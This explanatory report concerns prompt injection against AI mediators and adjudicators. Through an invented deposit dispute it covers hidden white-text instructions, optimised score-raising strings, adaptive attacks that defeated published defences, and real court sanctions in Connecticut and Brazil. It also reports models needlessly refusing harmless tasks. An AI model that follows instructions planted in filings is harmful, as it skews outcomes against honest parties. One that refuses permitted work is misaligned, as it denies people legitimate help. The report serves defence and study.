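# Sanitizing, paraphrasing and constraining what disputants submit to an AI mediator or adjudicator

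## What can go wrong when a model reads a disputant's own words?

An AI mediator or adjudicator is a language model that reads what the parties file and then helps them settle, recommends an outcome or decides the case. Each party therefore writes part of the text the model works from, and each has a stake in the result. Besides arguing its case, a party can use its filing to give the model instructions, plant text that no human reader will see, or exploit the model's biases. Before the model reads a submission, operators can strip hidden content, mark the party's text as data, run a detector over it, have another model rewrite or translate it, or make the parties fill in a short form. These defences stop some manipulation, but many of them also change what an honest party said.

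Such systems already handle real cases. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes one on its page *AI Arbitrator*. If both sides agree to the procedure, they file position statements, evidence and legal authority. The AI summarises these, the parties check the summaries, and the AI drafts an award that a human arbitrator revises and issues. AAA stresses that AI alone decides no case. In *A Human in the Loop*, Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) put this service at the far end of a range of AI uses that begins with sorting documents and summarising filings.

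*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) had people play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the buyer. In one condition, a second model rated the need to step in from one to ten after each message. When the score was above seven, a larger model, prompted to be neutral and seek a voluntary agreement, wrote to both sides. Either side could walk away.

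The three roles differ in what happens to the model's output. A mediating model sends messages and proposals that the parties can refuse. A recommending model drafts a recommendation for a person who makes the final decision, and that person may start from the draft instead of the file. A deciding model's output takes effect. Manipulation does more damage when the result is harder to refuse, but all three roles are open to it in the same way, because the parties supply the facts. Hale and Gratch's mediator even had figures for how much each side cared about each issue, which the human sellers had entered for themselves and the researchers had set for the buyer.

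### The deposit dispute

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. A tenant claims back a deposit of 1,200 euros. The landlord deducts 700 euros for a wall and 150 euros for cleaning. The tenant files this statement:

> I paid a deposit of 1,200 euros and I want all of it back. I cleaned the whole flat before I left. I may have scuffed the hallway wall a bit when I moved the sofa, I'm not sure, but it already had marks on it when I moved in. And isn't it funny that he never came to look at the place once in three years, not until I complained to the council about the damp, and then all of a sudden the wall is ruined. I lost my job in March and borrowed from my sister to pay the deposit on my new flat. If I don't get this money I can't make next month's rent.

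The landlord files this one:

> The tenancy ended on 30 June. I have deducted 850 euros from the 1,200 euro deposit. The hallway wall was in good condition at the start of the tenancy. At my inspection I found deep scratches along about two metres of it, and a painter charged 700 euros to repair and repaint the wall. The kitchen and bathroom were dirty, and a cleaning company charged 150 euros. I attach both invoices and four photographs of the wall. I will return the remaining 350 euros.

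Neither statement contains a trick. The tenant's is harder to process without losing information. Its admission about the wall comes with two hedges ("may have", "I'm not sure") and a counter-claim. The sarcastic sentence about the council contains a relevant fact. If the landlord never inspected before the complaint, he may have no record of the wall from the middle of the tenancy, and he may have had a motive to look for damage. The hardship has no bearing on who scratched the wall, but a mediator could use it, for instance to get the undisputed 350 euros paid at once.

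### From upload to prompt

When the parties upload files, software converts each one into something the model can take in, and the result depends on the file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's developer interface extracts the text of a PDF and makes an image of each page, and models with vision receive both. It extracts only the text of a Word file, so if the landlord pasted his four photographs into a Word document, the model would get his description of the scratches but no pictures. For a spreadsheet, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary, so a model has already interpreted the party's figures before the deciding model receives them. Anthropic's *PDF support* also describes giving the model both an image of every page and the extracted text. These two versions of a PDF may not match, and a person who opens the file sees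 only one of them.

The operator's software then assembles the prompt by joining the operator's instructions (say, "read both statements and propose a fair division of the deposit") to the extracted submissions. Developers usually write this as a list of messages with roles, such as a system message for the operator's directions and a user message for the rest. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to widely used open-source software, explains that the software converts the list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, with special tokens marking where each message begins. The model has no separate channel for each role and generates its response by continuing this sequence.

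In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) treat the prompt as a trusted part followed by an untrusted part. The same function turns every token in both parts into a vector, a list of numbers, and a given token always gets the same vector. The word "deposit" therefore starts out with the same vector in the operator's instruction and the landlord's statement, with no tag for who wrote it. At each later step the model computes weighted sums over all positions in the text, so the landlord's words feed into the same calculation as the operator's.

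The three researchers then ask how well anyone could tell from such a vector whether it came from the trusted or the untrusted part. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce vectors in exactly the same proportions and 1 when they never produce the same vector. With a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser still errs 5 per cent of the time. Only a TV of exactly 1 gives certainty.

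The starting vectors for instructions and submissions clearly overlap, because both kinds of text use the same vocabulary. For vectors deeper in the network, which context has altered, the researchers assume an overlap and do not derive it. They argue that training and filtering inside such a model can never make manipulation impossible, but they leave open how rare it could become. They exempt designs that keep the two kinds of text structurally separate and designs in which a separate program authorises the model's actions. In the deposit dispute, such a program could ensure that no award exceeds 1,200 euros, but it could not work out the right amount within that limit.

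Security engineers had reached a similar view from practice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved that with queries that fix in advance which part is the command, so the database never runs the rest. Language models have no equivalent, and he doubts they will get one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise calls delimiters and role labels useful practice that creates no hard boundary.

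David C advises limiting the damage, and cites a rule of thumb that a model which handles a party's text should have no more power than that party has. The rule suits an email assistant, which can read a stranger's message without permission to send money. It works badly in a dispute because the tenant has no power to award herself the deposit, so a model with no more power than the tenant could not decide the case. The operator also cannot tell the model to let nothing in a submission affect the result, because a party is entitled to change the result by argument. The defences have to let arguments affect the result and stop anything else in the submission from doing so.

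### Five things a party can do

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model has to process, so that the model follows it as an instruction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a study of AI in scientific peer review, separates direct injection, where the attacker edits the prompt itself, from indirect injection through a document. Authors who submit a paper cannot edit the reviewer's prompt, so they can only inject text through the paper. A party that files a statement with an AI mediator or adjudicator is in the same position, and so is an applicant for research money. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the applicant's proposal as a document under an adversary's control.

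The most notorious form is the hidden instruction. Ben Ammar and Shearman's *Prompt Injection* (2026) lists white text on a white page, tiny type, file metadata and zero-width characters as ways to hide one, and reports that a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers in May 2026 over a hidden line in a pleading. A defence can at least check for hidden instructions mechanically, by looking for text that the software extracts but the visible page doesn't show.

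A party can also write its instruction in plain sight. Such instructions are hard to define because pleadings are full of requests to the decision-maker. "Please disregard the photographs, they show a different flat" is an imperative, but also a proper argument. An open injection tries to change how the model does its job without giving a reason that bears on the case. Crude attempts can work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models that score or compare texts, the closest well-studied task to weighing two parties' statements. In one study it covers, by Maloyan and Namiot, a simple command to override the instructions did better than a more elaborate barrage of words on all five models tested. Across the study's attacks, average success ran from 50 to 68 per cent on openly available models and from 27 to 44 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude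 3 Opus. Those models are old by now and the tasks were not disputes, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is today.

A program can search for strings that raise a model's score by trying out words or characters and keeping whatever works, and the resulting strings need not mean anything. Raina and colleagues, in work that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, used a small open model to find phrases of as few as four words that raised the score of any text they were added to. The phrases also worked on larger models that had not been used in the search, including GPT-3.5, so a party could prepare such a string without access to the deciding model. Scoring each text separately proved much more vulnerable than comparing two texts side by side, so the attack is less of a concern where a model weighs a tenant's case against a landlord's than where it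 rates each claim by itself.

A submission's form can also persuade a model, through its position, length, fluency or air of authority. Al Masoud and colleagues note that model judges can favour a text for its place in the sequence, whatever its quality. They also cover a study by Zhao and colleagues in which stock phrases that introduce a line of reasoning led model judges to accept empty answers as correct, in the worst cases about 80 per cent of the time. Form can sway a model even when nobody intends to manipulate it. The landlord's statement is orderly and full of figures while the tenant's rambles, so a model that rewards orderliness would favour the landlord.

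Finally, a party can assert things that are false. Heep and colleagues recount an English case over 89.4 million pounds in which the claimant's side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. A court can check a citation against a library, but the conflict in the deposit dispute is harder to resolve. The tenant says the wall had marks when she moved in, and the landlord says it was in good condition. Rewriting either statement cannot settle that, though an inventory from the first day of the tenancy might.

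Intake defences address the first four of these problems but not the fifth, false statements. They work on the words and the file, and a false sentence can be clean, visible, brief and polite. Testing whether it is true takes other evidence or questions to the witness, and some services avoid the hardest part of this by limiting which cases they accept. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that AAA's limit to documents-only disputes excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility. Having the parties check the summaries helps with honest misreadings, but a party has little reason to correct a summary that errs in its favour.

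### How researchers measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Utility is how well the system does its job with the defence on. A false positive is an honest submission that the defence treats as an attack. For defences that alter the text, fidelity is how well the processed version keeps the facts, claims, emphasis and uncertainty of the original.

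Suppose an operator tests a filter on 500 honest deposit disputes, which contain 1,000 statements, and on 100 more disputes in which testers have planted an instruction in one statement. Without the filter, the model gives the testers the outcome they wanted in 40 of the 100 disputes, an attack success rate of 40 per cent. With the filter, the rate falls to 5 per cent. The filter also blocks 30 of the 1,000 honest statements, a false positive rate of 3 per cent. The model agrees with a panel of experts on 450 of the 500 honest disputes without the filter and on 430 with it, so utility falls from 90 to 86 per cent.

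The measured success rate of injections depends on what the testers count as success. If they ask for a full refund in cases where the tenant would have won one anyway, the rate means nothing, so they need to test for outcomes the model would not reach without the injection. If they count only full refunds, they miss an injection that gains a party 200 euros. The rate also depends on the operator's wording. Al Masoud and colleagues report a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

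Fidelity is hard to measure with a single number. Suppose a model shortens the tenant's statement to "The tenant admits scuffing the wall, disputes the cleaning charge and asks for the full deposit." Nearly every word has some basis in what she wrote, but the summary omits her hedges, the earlier marks and the council, which makes the landlord's case look stronger.

The 5 per cent in the example came from a static attack, which the testers wrote without regard to the filter. In an adaptive attack, testers learn how the filter works and revise the text until it passes. If 32 of the 100 planted instructions then succeed, the filter has done little against a determined party. David C describes the simplest case, a filter that blocks known phrases. An attacker can defeat it by rewording, and there are endless ways to reword. Maloyan and Namiot found that attackers got past single defences between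 32 and 67 per cent of the time.

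## Can a model be made to treat a submission as evidence and not as instructions?

The least intrusive defence leaves the tenant's statement unchanged and labels it as hers. An operator can add the label in the prompt, and a developer can train the model to treat text labelled this way as evidence and not as instructions. Engineers can also limit what the system can do once a model has read the statement. These methods target planted instructions, hidden or visible. They do nothing about a fluent but empty argument, because it contains no instruction to ignore.

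### Labels in the prompt

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters, with a line in the prompt stating that everything between them comes from a party and contains no orders. A party who guesses the closing delimiter can type it into the statement to make the text after it look like the operator's. Generating random delimiters for each case prevents that. But the model still processes any order between the delimiters together with the operator's orders, so it may follow it.

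In 2024 Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, a set of ways to make the label harder for the model to miss. Delimiting is the mildest. Datamarking labels every word by putting a special character between words, so that the tenant's second sentence becomes "I^cleaned^the^whole^flat^before^I^left". The prompt explains that text with this character in it is material to read and never an order. Encoding changes the text most. It converts the whole statement into a code such as Base64, a standard way of writing any file in plain characters, which the model decodes as it reads. An order from the party then no longer resembles one from the operator. Delimiting and datamarking keep every word of the original. Encoding does too, in principle, but a model that decodes badly may get a figure wrong, and the tenant would have no way of noticing.

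Sandwiching repeats the operator's task after the untrusted text. In the deposit dispute, the prompt would contain the instruction "propose a fair division of the deposit", then both statements, then the same instruction again. Models tend to give extra weight to recent commands. Without the repetition, the last thing in the prompt that looks like a command might come from whichever party's statement the software put second.

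### Labels in training

Prompt labels rely on the model's general training to do what prompts ask. Developers can also train it directly to distinguish evidence from instructions, usually starting with a separate message role for untrusted text. Many developers would paste both parties' statements into the user message, which gives them the role that the model associates with the person it works for. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the separate role can be new or an existing one, such as the "tool" role that carries search results and file contents. Well-written software stops a party's text from breaking out of its role, but the party can still use ordinary characters to imitate a message from the operator.

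StruQ, a method from 2024, combined such a separation with training. Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LocalAlign*, describe how it works. Reserved tokens mark the field for commands and the field for data, and a front end keeps those tokens out of anything an outsider supplies. The developers then train the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an order planted in the data field, and in both cases supply the answer to the real command as the correct one. The training loss is

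L = −log p(correct answer | input)

which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, whatever the data field contains.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, trains the model to rank text by its source. The operator's system message ranks above the user's message, and both rank above text that arrives through tools. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. SecAlign goes back to two fields but trains the model differently. Each training example pairs an answer to the real command with an answer to the planted one, and the model learns to prefer the first. Meta-SecAlign, a later version, plants the commands in varying positions and uses answers the model itself wrote.

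These methods aim at different behaviour. Chen and colleagues separate three goals: ignoring injected content altogether, processing text that looks like an instruction without obeying it, and following an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the trusted prompt. If a tenant asks the model to disregard photographs because they show a different flat, a model that has learned the first goal too thoroughly would skip her request, and she would lose a good objection. A decision-maker needs the second goal, so that it considers whether the photographs show a different flat without automatically excluding them. Chen and colleagues train for the first goal and expect that existing ways of choosing training data could improve the second. An operator could check whether a model skips such objections by filing the same one as a request and as a plain statement, then comparing the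 outcomes.

### What happened when the attackers knew the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, assumed, as is conventional in computer security, that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close they came to succeeding, and revised the best ones.

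They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use a model's internal workings to calculate which wording changes help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best texts so far, while a second model scores each result from one to ten and comments on it. The fourth method was a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 people, who could see how the target system responded and try again.

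For spotlighting and sandwiching the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to email, files and chat. Each test pairs a user's request with a task that an attacker has planted in something the assistant reads, such as sending a message to an outsider. With the benchmark's fixed attack text, success rates were as low as 1 per cent. With the search attack, which had up to 800 attempts per test, they rose above 95 per cent for both defences. That headline hides differences between models:

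| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

*Success of the fixed attack → success of the search attack, from Nasr and colleagues.*

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither prompt label helped much, even against the fixed text. When the search attack succeeded on that model, it took a median of 13 attempts without a defence and 14 with either label. Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini, though nearly half the attacks still succeeded. It also reduced the share of normal tasks that Llama 3.3 completed from 57 to 39 per cent, but that share did not fall for the two newer models. The paper describes a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, so the figures don't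 show how well datamarking or encoding would have worked.

Training fared little better. Meta-SecAlign, in the bottom row of the table, had an attack success rate of 96 per cent under search, compared with the 2 per cent its developers had reported on the fixed attack. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried when the attacker's goal was to make the model output a set phrase. Most of the texts that succeeded against the trained models imitated messages from the system itself. Against sandwiching, a common trick was to present the planted task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could answer the user. Repeating the user's task does not help there, because the planted task is presented as necessary for it.

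On the 29 tests where people competed against the automated search attack, at least one participant succeeded on every test, while the search attack succeeded on 69 per cent.

The instruction hierarchy was not one of the 12, but Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, attacked GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to follow it. Fixed attacks never succeeded on their test, but an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 97 per cent.

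How far this applies to a dispute depends partly on how many attempts a party gets. The tenant files one statement and cannot withdraw it to try another. But if the service runs on a publicly available model, she can guess the operator's prompt and test drafts at home first, and 14 attempts take an afternoon at most. A letting agency with hundreds of deposit disputes a year can also learn from the outcomes of real cases.

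### Training towards the clean answer

Chen and colleagues accept the verdict on Meta-SecAlign and trace the failure to its training. One problem is SecAlign's loss function, which rewards the model for preferring the good answer but also keeps it close to the starting model so that it can still do ordinary work. Because the starting model follows injected instructions, the training pulls the new model both away from that insecure behaviour and back towards it.

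Their remedy begins with an imaginary ideal model, which they call an oracle. Faced with a clean input, the oracle answers as the undefended model would, so it loses no ability. When the input contains an injected order, the oracle answers as if somebody had removed the order. Put together, these two requirements mean that

oracle's answer to the injected input = undefended model's answer to the clean input

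Trainers have no oracle to supply the right output, but they planted the instruction themselves, so they can run the undefended model on the clean version and use its output as the target. This target is attractive for a decision-maker because the award on a tenant's statement should be the same with or without a planted instruction.

The loss can be written in a few symbols. Let G be how strongly the new model prefers the good answer to the bad one when the order is present, measured as a difference in log-probability. Let R be the same preference in the undefended model. Then

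L = −log σ(β × (G − R))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. SecAlign and SecPO share this formula. SecAlign measures R on the input with the planted order, and SecPO measures it on the clean input.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new model has learned to prefer the good answer by 3. When the undefended model reads the injected input, it prefers the bad answer by 5, so R is −5 and the SecAlign loss is about 0.37. When it reads the clean input, it prefers the good answer by 20, because nothing in the text suggests the bad one. R is then 20 and the SecPO loss is about 1.87. The SecAlign loss is already low because the new model is being compared with one that follows the injected instruction, so further training changes it little. SecPO's higher loss leads to larger changes, especially on the examples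 where the injected instruction most affected the undefended model.

Chen and colleagues found the other fault in the training examples, which contained only simple, fixed injections. For each example, they had an attacking model write eight candidate injections, tested them on the model being trained, and refined them over 30 rounds. The model then trained on the best of these 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the resulting injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without a new search.

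They then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 AgentDojo tests, again with up to 800 attempts each. It succeeded in 81.3 per cent of tests against the undefended model and 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign's training, so the older method helped very little. Against SecPO's training it succeeded in 8.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 17.2 per cent because there were only 80 tests. All these runs also used sandwiching, so the 8.8 per cent reflects both defences together. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

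Both changes contributed. On a separate test of instruction-following, the same attack succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time against a model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, 60.9 per cent with the stronger examples added, and 13.3 per cent with the loss changed as well. The attacks that still worked on the agent tasks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's job. They also cost more to find, about 35 dollars on average against 6 for Meta-SecAlign, but that would deter few landlords with 850 euros at stake.

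Shilov and colleagues tried a different approach, closer to the structural separation that Pant, Lohani and Kumar exempted from their argument that manipulation is always possible. A language model contains many attention heads, components that decide how much each token draws on every other token. They gave each head a small set of adjustable gates that can reduce its attention to untrusted text. A head that helps the model follow instructions can then learn to attend mostly to the operator, while other heads still process the content of the party's statement. On GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate of the strongest reinforcement-learning attack fell from 97 to 10 per cent, compared with 85 per cent under SecAlign. Part of that gain may be due to a weak attacker, since the one trained against the gated model succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from. Attackers with full access to the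 model's internals still succeeded 50 per cent of the time, using about three times as much computing.

They also found that SecAlign's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt included worked examples. On one exam-style benchmark with five examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56 per cent untreated, 16 per cent with SecAlign and 55 per cent with gates. SecAlign also did worse at later turns of a conversation once untrusted text had appeared. Both problems matter to a dispute service, which might show the model five past awards as a guide or run a mediation over several rounds.

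### From agent tasks to awards

Most of these tests count an attack as successful when an assistant performs an action it should not, like sending an email. An adjudicator compromised by an injection would still produce an award in the right format, but the figure would favor one side somewhat more than it should.

Gong and colleagues give a reason to expect that this is harder to prevent. Meta-SecAlign's training examples tend to have bad answers far from the good one, for instance "98" where the right answer is "True". An order that asks for "False" leads to an answer of the same kind as the right one, and the trained model is more likely to give it. An award of 500 euros in place of 350 is a near miss of the same kind. Across 6,133 examples, they found that the closer the attacker's answer was to the correct one, the more probable it was, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). They generated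 near-miss answers for training and gave the closest ones more weight. On a set of questions about research papers, attacks with no automated optimisation then succeeded 7 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The models were small, with four and eight billion parameters.

The cases in Chen and colleagues' tests that most resemble an attempt to change a verdict are 481 in which the injected text tries to change a value, conclusion or action central to the task. In one, the model has to diagnose a patient and the injected text asks for a plausible wrong diagnosis. SecPO's model followed such instructions in 12.3 per cent of cases and Meta-SecAlign's in 55.1 per cent. That is encouraging, but the injections were fixed texts, and no attacker revised them to get past the defence. All five systems with published figures on the benchmark, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus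 5, also did worse on these cases than on the benchmark as a whole.

A false diagnosis is also easier to spot than a skewed award. The researchers could check against a reference diagnosis, while fair-minded arbitrators could differ by 100 euros on the wall. To test for a skewed award, an operator would have to run many disputes with and without the planted text and measure the average change in the award. Neither SecPO nor LocalAlign includes such a test.

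Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the trusted prompt word for word, which few parties would unless the service publishes its prompt for openness. They assume too that the user is honest and that only outside documents are hostile. This suits an adjudicator that reads filed statements, because the operator can label everything the parties send as untrusted. It suits a chat-based mediator poorly, because the mediator has to follow some of the parties' instructions. When the landlord types "tell her I'd settle for 500", the mediator should do as he asks, but he is also the person most likely to slip in an instruction it should refuse.

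Finally, the training aims to reproduce the undefended model's output. If that model favours orderly statements over rambling ones, the defended version will still favour a landlord whose statement is the more orderly one.

### What developers report for the newest models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents they release with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases with a single attempt and in 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the security firm Gray Swan supplied the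 benchmark, and Anthropic also reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 tests in which it operated a web browser.

OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. In the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones succeeded. An injection in a filed statement counts as indirect if the operator passes the statement to the model as a document.

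These percentages are hard to compare because the tasks and attacks differed. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20.8 per cent of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in only 11.3 per cent after up to 800 attempts in Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also varied with the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts.

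Models can also be too cautious. On a benchmark of 60 harmless tasks that require the model to act on what it reads, Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70 per cent and GPT-5.5 83 per cent, and they attribute much of the gap to needless refusals. In a dispute, such a refusal would harm a party whose honest statement happened to look suspicious.

### Isolating the reader

Engineers can also accept that the model will sometimes follow instructions planted in a submission, and design the system to limit the harm. In one such design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return answers. A second model plans the work and controls the tools, and it never sees that text.

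CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this idea. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. When the program needs a fact from a document, it calls the quarantined reader, which returns a value of a fixed type, such as a date or an amount. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before any action. If the user asks to email a report to a colleague, an instruction in the report cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anybody opened the report.

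Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their main attack tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what a system can do.

In the deposit dispute, the program might have the reader report whether there is an invoice for the wall, how much it was for, and whether the tenant disputes that she caused the damage. It would then calculate the award by rule. No sentence in either statement could make the system pay 5,000 euros, write to a third party or open another couple's file. But the award depends on the reader's answers, which the statements are meant to determine. An injected order that makes the reader return "damage: none" can therefore change the award without altering the program.

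Fixed types limit what can pass through: a model that reads a submission and can only answer "yes", "no" or "disputed" cannot pass an instruction to the next model. But it also cannot accurately record the tenant's statement "I may have scuffed the hallway wall a bit", which is neither an admission nor a denial.

Isolation is more useful for keeping the parties' texts apart. If one reader handles the tenant's statement and another the landlord's, an instruction in the tenant's statement cannot change how the system reads the landlord's invoices, though a later step still has to weigh the two readers' answers against each other. A mediator often holds private information as well, such as each side's priorities, which Hale and Gratch's mediator had. A reader that has never received the landlord's lowest acceptable figure cannot reveal it, whatever instructions the tenant's statement contains.

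## How is hidden text found and removed?

The defences in the last section leave a party's file unchanged. Hidden text is the obvious thing to remove, because a party who wants an argument weighed has little reason to make it invisible. In 2026, courts in Connecticut and Brazil caught litigants hiding instructions to AI in their filings. The Connecticut court used no AI to read filings, while the Brazilian court had a tool that checked for such text.

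### Two filings with invisible instructions

Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group over privacy and access to health records, filed a motion for default judgment on 24 July 2026. It contained instructions, in white text on the white page, for any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and reverse the clerk's earlier refusal. Judge Walter Spader's decision of 6 August describes the type only as "tiny-point"; Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length. Koebler (2026), *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, gives the size as 3 points, and the law firm Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, gives 4.

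Accounts of who noticed the hidden text differ too. The court's first order mentions extra white space in two of the filings. Koebler credits someone working for the court, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, credit the judge, who was reading on paper. Elliott was caught because white text, though invisible on a printout, still leaves a gap where its lines are.

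After the court warned him, Elliott hid more text in later filings, including one on the morning of his hearing. The law firm Alston & Bird describes these later messages as nonsense rather than further instructions. Elliott claimed he had been auditing the court's use of AI and that the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had affected no ruling, but Spader punished the attempt. A Connecticut rule from June already required filers to verify what AI tools produce, but it did not cover tampering with what the tools read, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority to withdraw Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott can continue his case, but according to another commentary on Mondaq he must file on paper and in person.

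Spader cited a Brazilian judgment in support, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. The labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, issued it on 12 May 2026. A farm machinery operator was claiming about 842,500 reais from his employer, and the petition from his two lawyers contained white text on a white background. The text instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. The judge fined the lawyers 84,250 reais (about 16,000 US dollars), which was a tenth of the claim and, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*, half the legal maximum. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the text had no effect because the employer had not filed a defence. The judge did not punish the client, who won part of his claim.

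The court used Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges analyse filings and draft decisions. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), citing the judgment, credits Galileu with finding the hidden text and adds that the court then changed the font colour to reveal it. In a statement included in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), the court that developed the tool says that Galileu alerted the user and excluded the hidden text from its processing, and that the judge examined the text himself before acting. Sagin instead credits the judge, and writes that the public documentation for most Brazilian court systems shows no such automatic filter. The developers have an interest in claiming credit, but TNOnline reports that the judgment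 also mentions the alert and the block. Reports also differ on who was fined. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* names two law firms, while others name two lawyers.

The lawyers denied bad faith. They said they had aimed the text at the employer's lawyers, who might have used AI to write the defence, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. The wording fits that account, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge held that the text could also have affected a draft judgment.

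Brazilian courts have since caught other attempts. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for a hidden instruction, and *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* (Ferreira Júnior, 2026) reports that the court's own system found it. *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* (Centrum.cz) reports that another high court announced a 20,000-real fine on 20 October over commands that a filer had hidden partly in a page footer. These cases reveal little about how many attempts went undetected.

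### Where a file can hide words

A PDF stores each piece of text with its colour, size and position on the page. Software that extracts the text for a model usually keeps only the characters, so white text looks like any other text. To check for hidden text, Sagin suggests selecting everything in a PDF, copying it and pasting it into a plain text editor.

Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, sent them technical guidance on hidden text in June. Besides tiny and low-contrast type, its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) lists text outside the visible area of the page, hidden layers, and objects that cover others, such as a photograph placed over a paragraph.

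Other parts of a file never appear on the printed page. Metadata records the author, subject and keywords, and a party can type anything into those fields. A Word file may hold comments and tracked changes, including deleted sentences. An image can have alternative text, a description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. If the landlord in the deposit dispute pasted his photographs into a Word file, he could attach a description of the scratches to each one, and the tenant would probably never look at it. Whether the model receives these descriptions depends on the extraction software.

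A party can also hide things at the level of single characters. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbers, includes characters that have no width and tell software where a line may break or how to join letters. A word with one of these characters inside it looks normal on the page, but a filter that searches for the word may not find it. Look-alike letters have a similar effect. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks exactly like the Latin "a", so two words can look identical to a person but be different to a computer. Both tricks survive copying into a plain text editor, because the characters are part of the text.

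### Cleaning the text

The CNJ wants checks to begin when the document arrives, preferably in a system separate from the AI that writes the answer. It argues that checking what the model writes is not enough, because a hidden instruction can shape a summary that still looks impartial.

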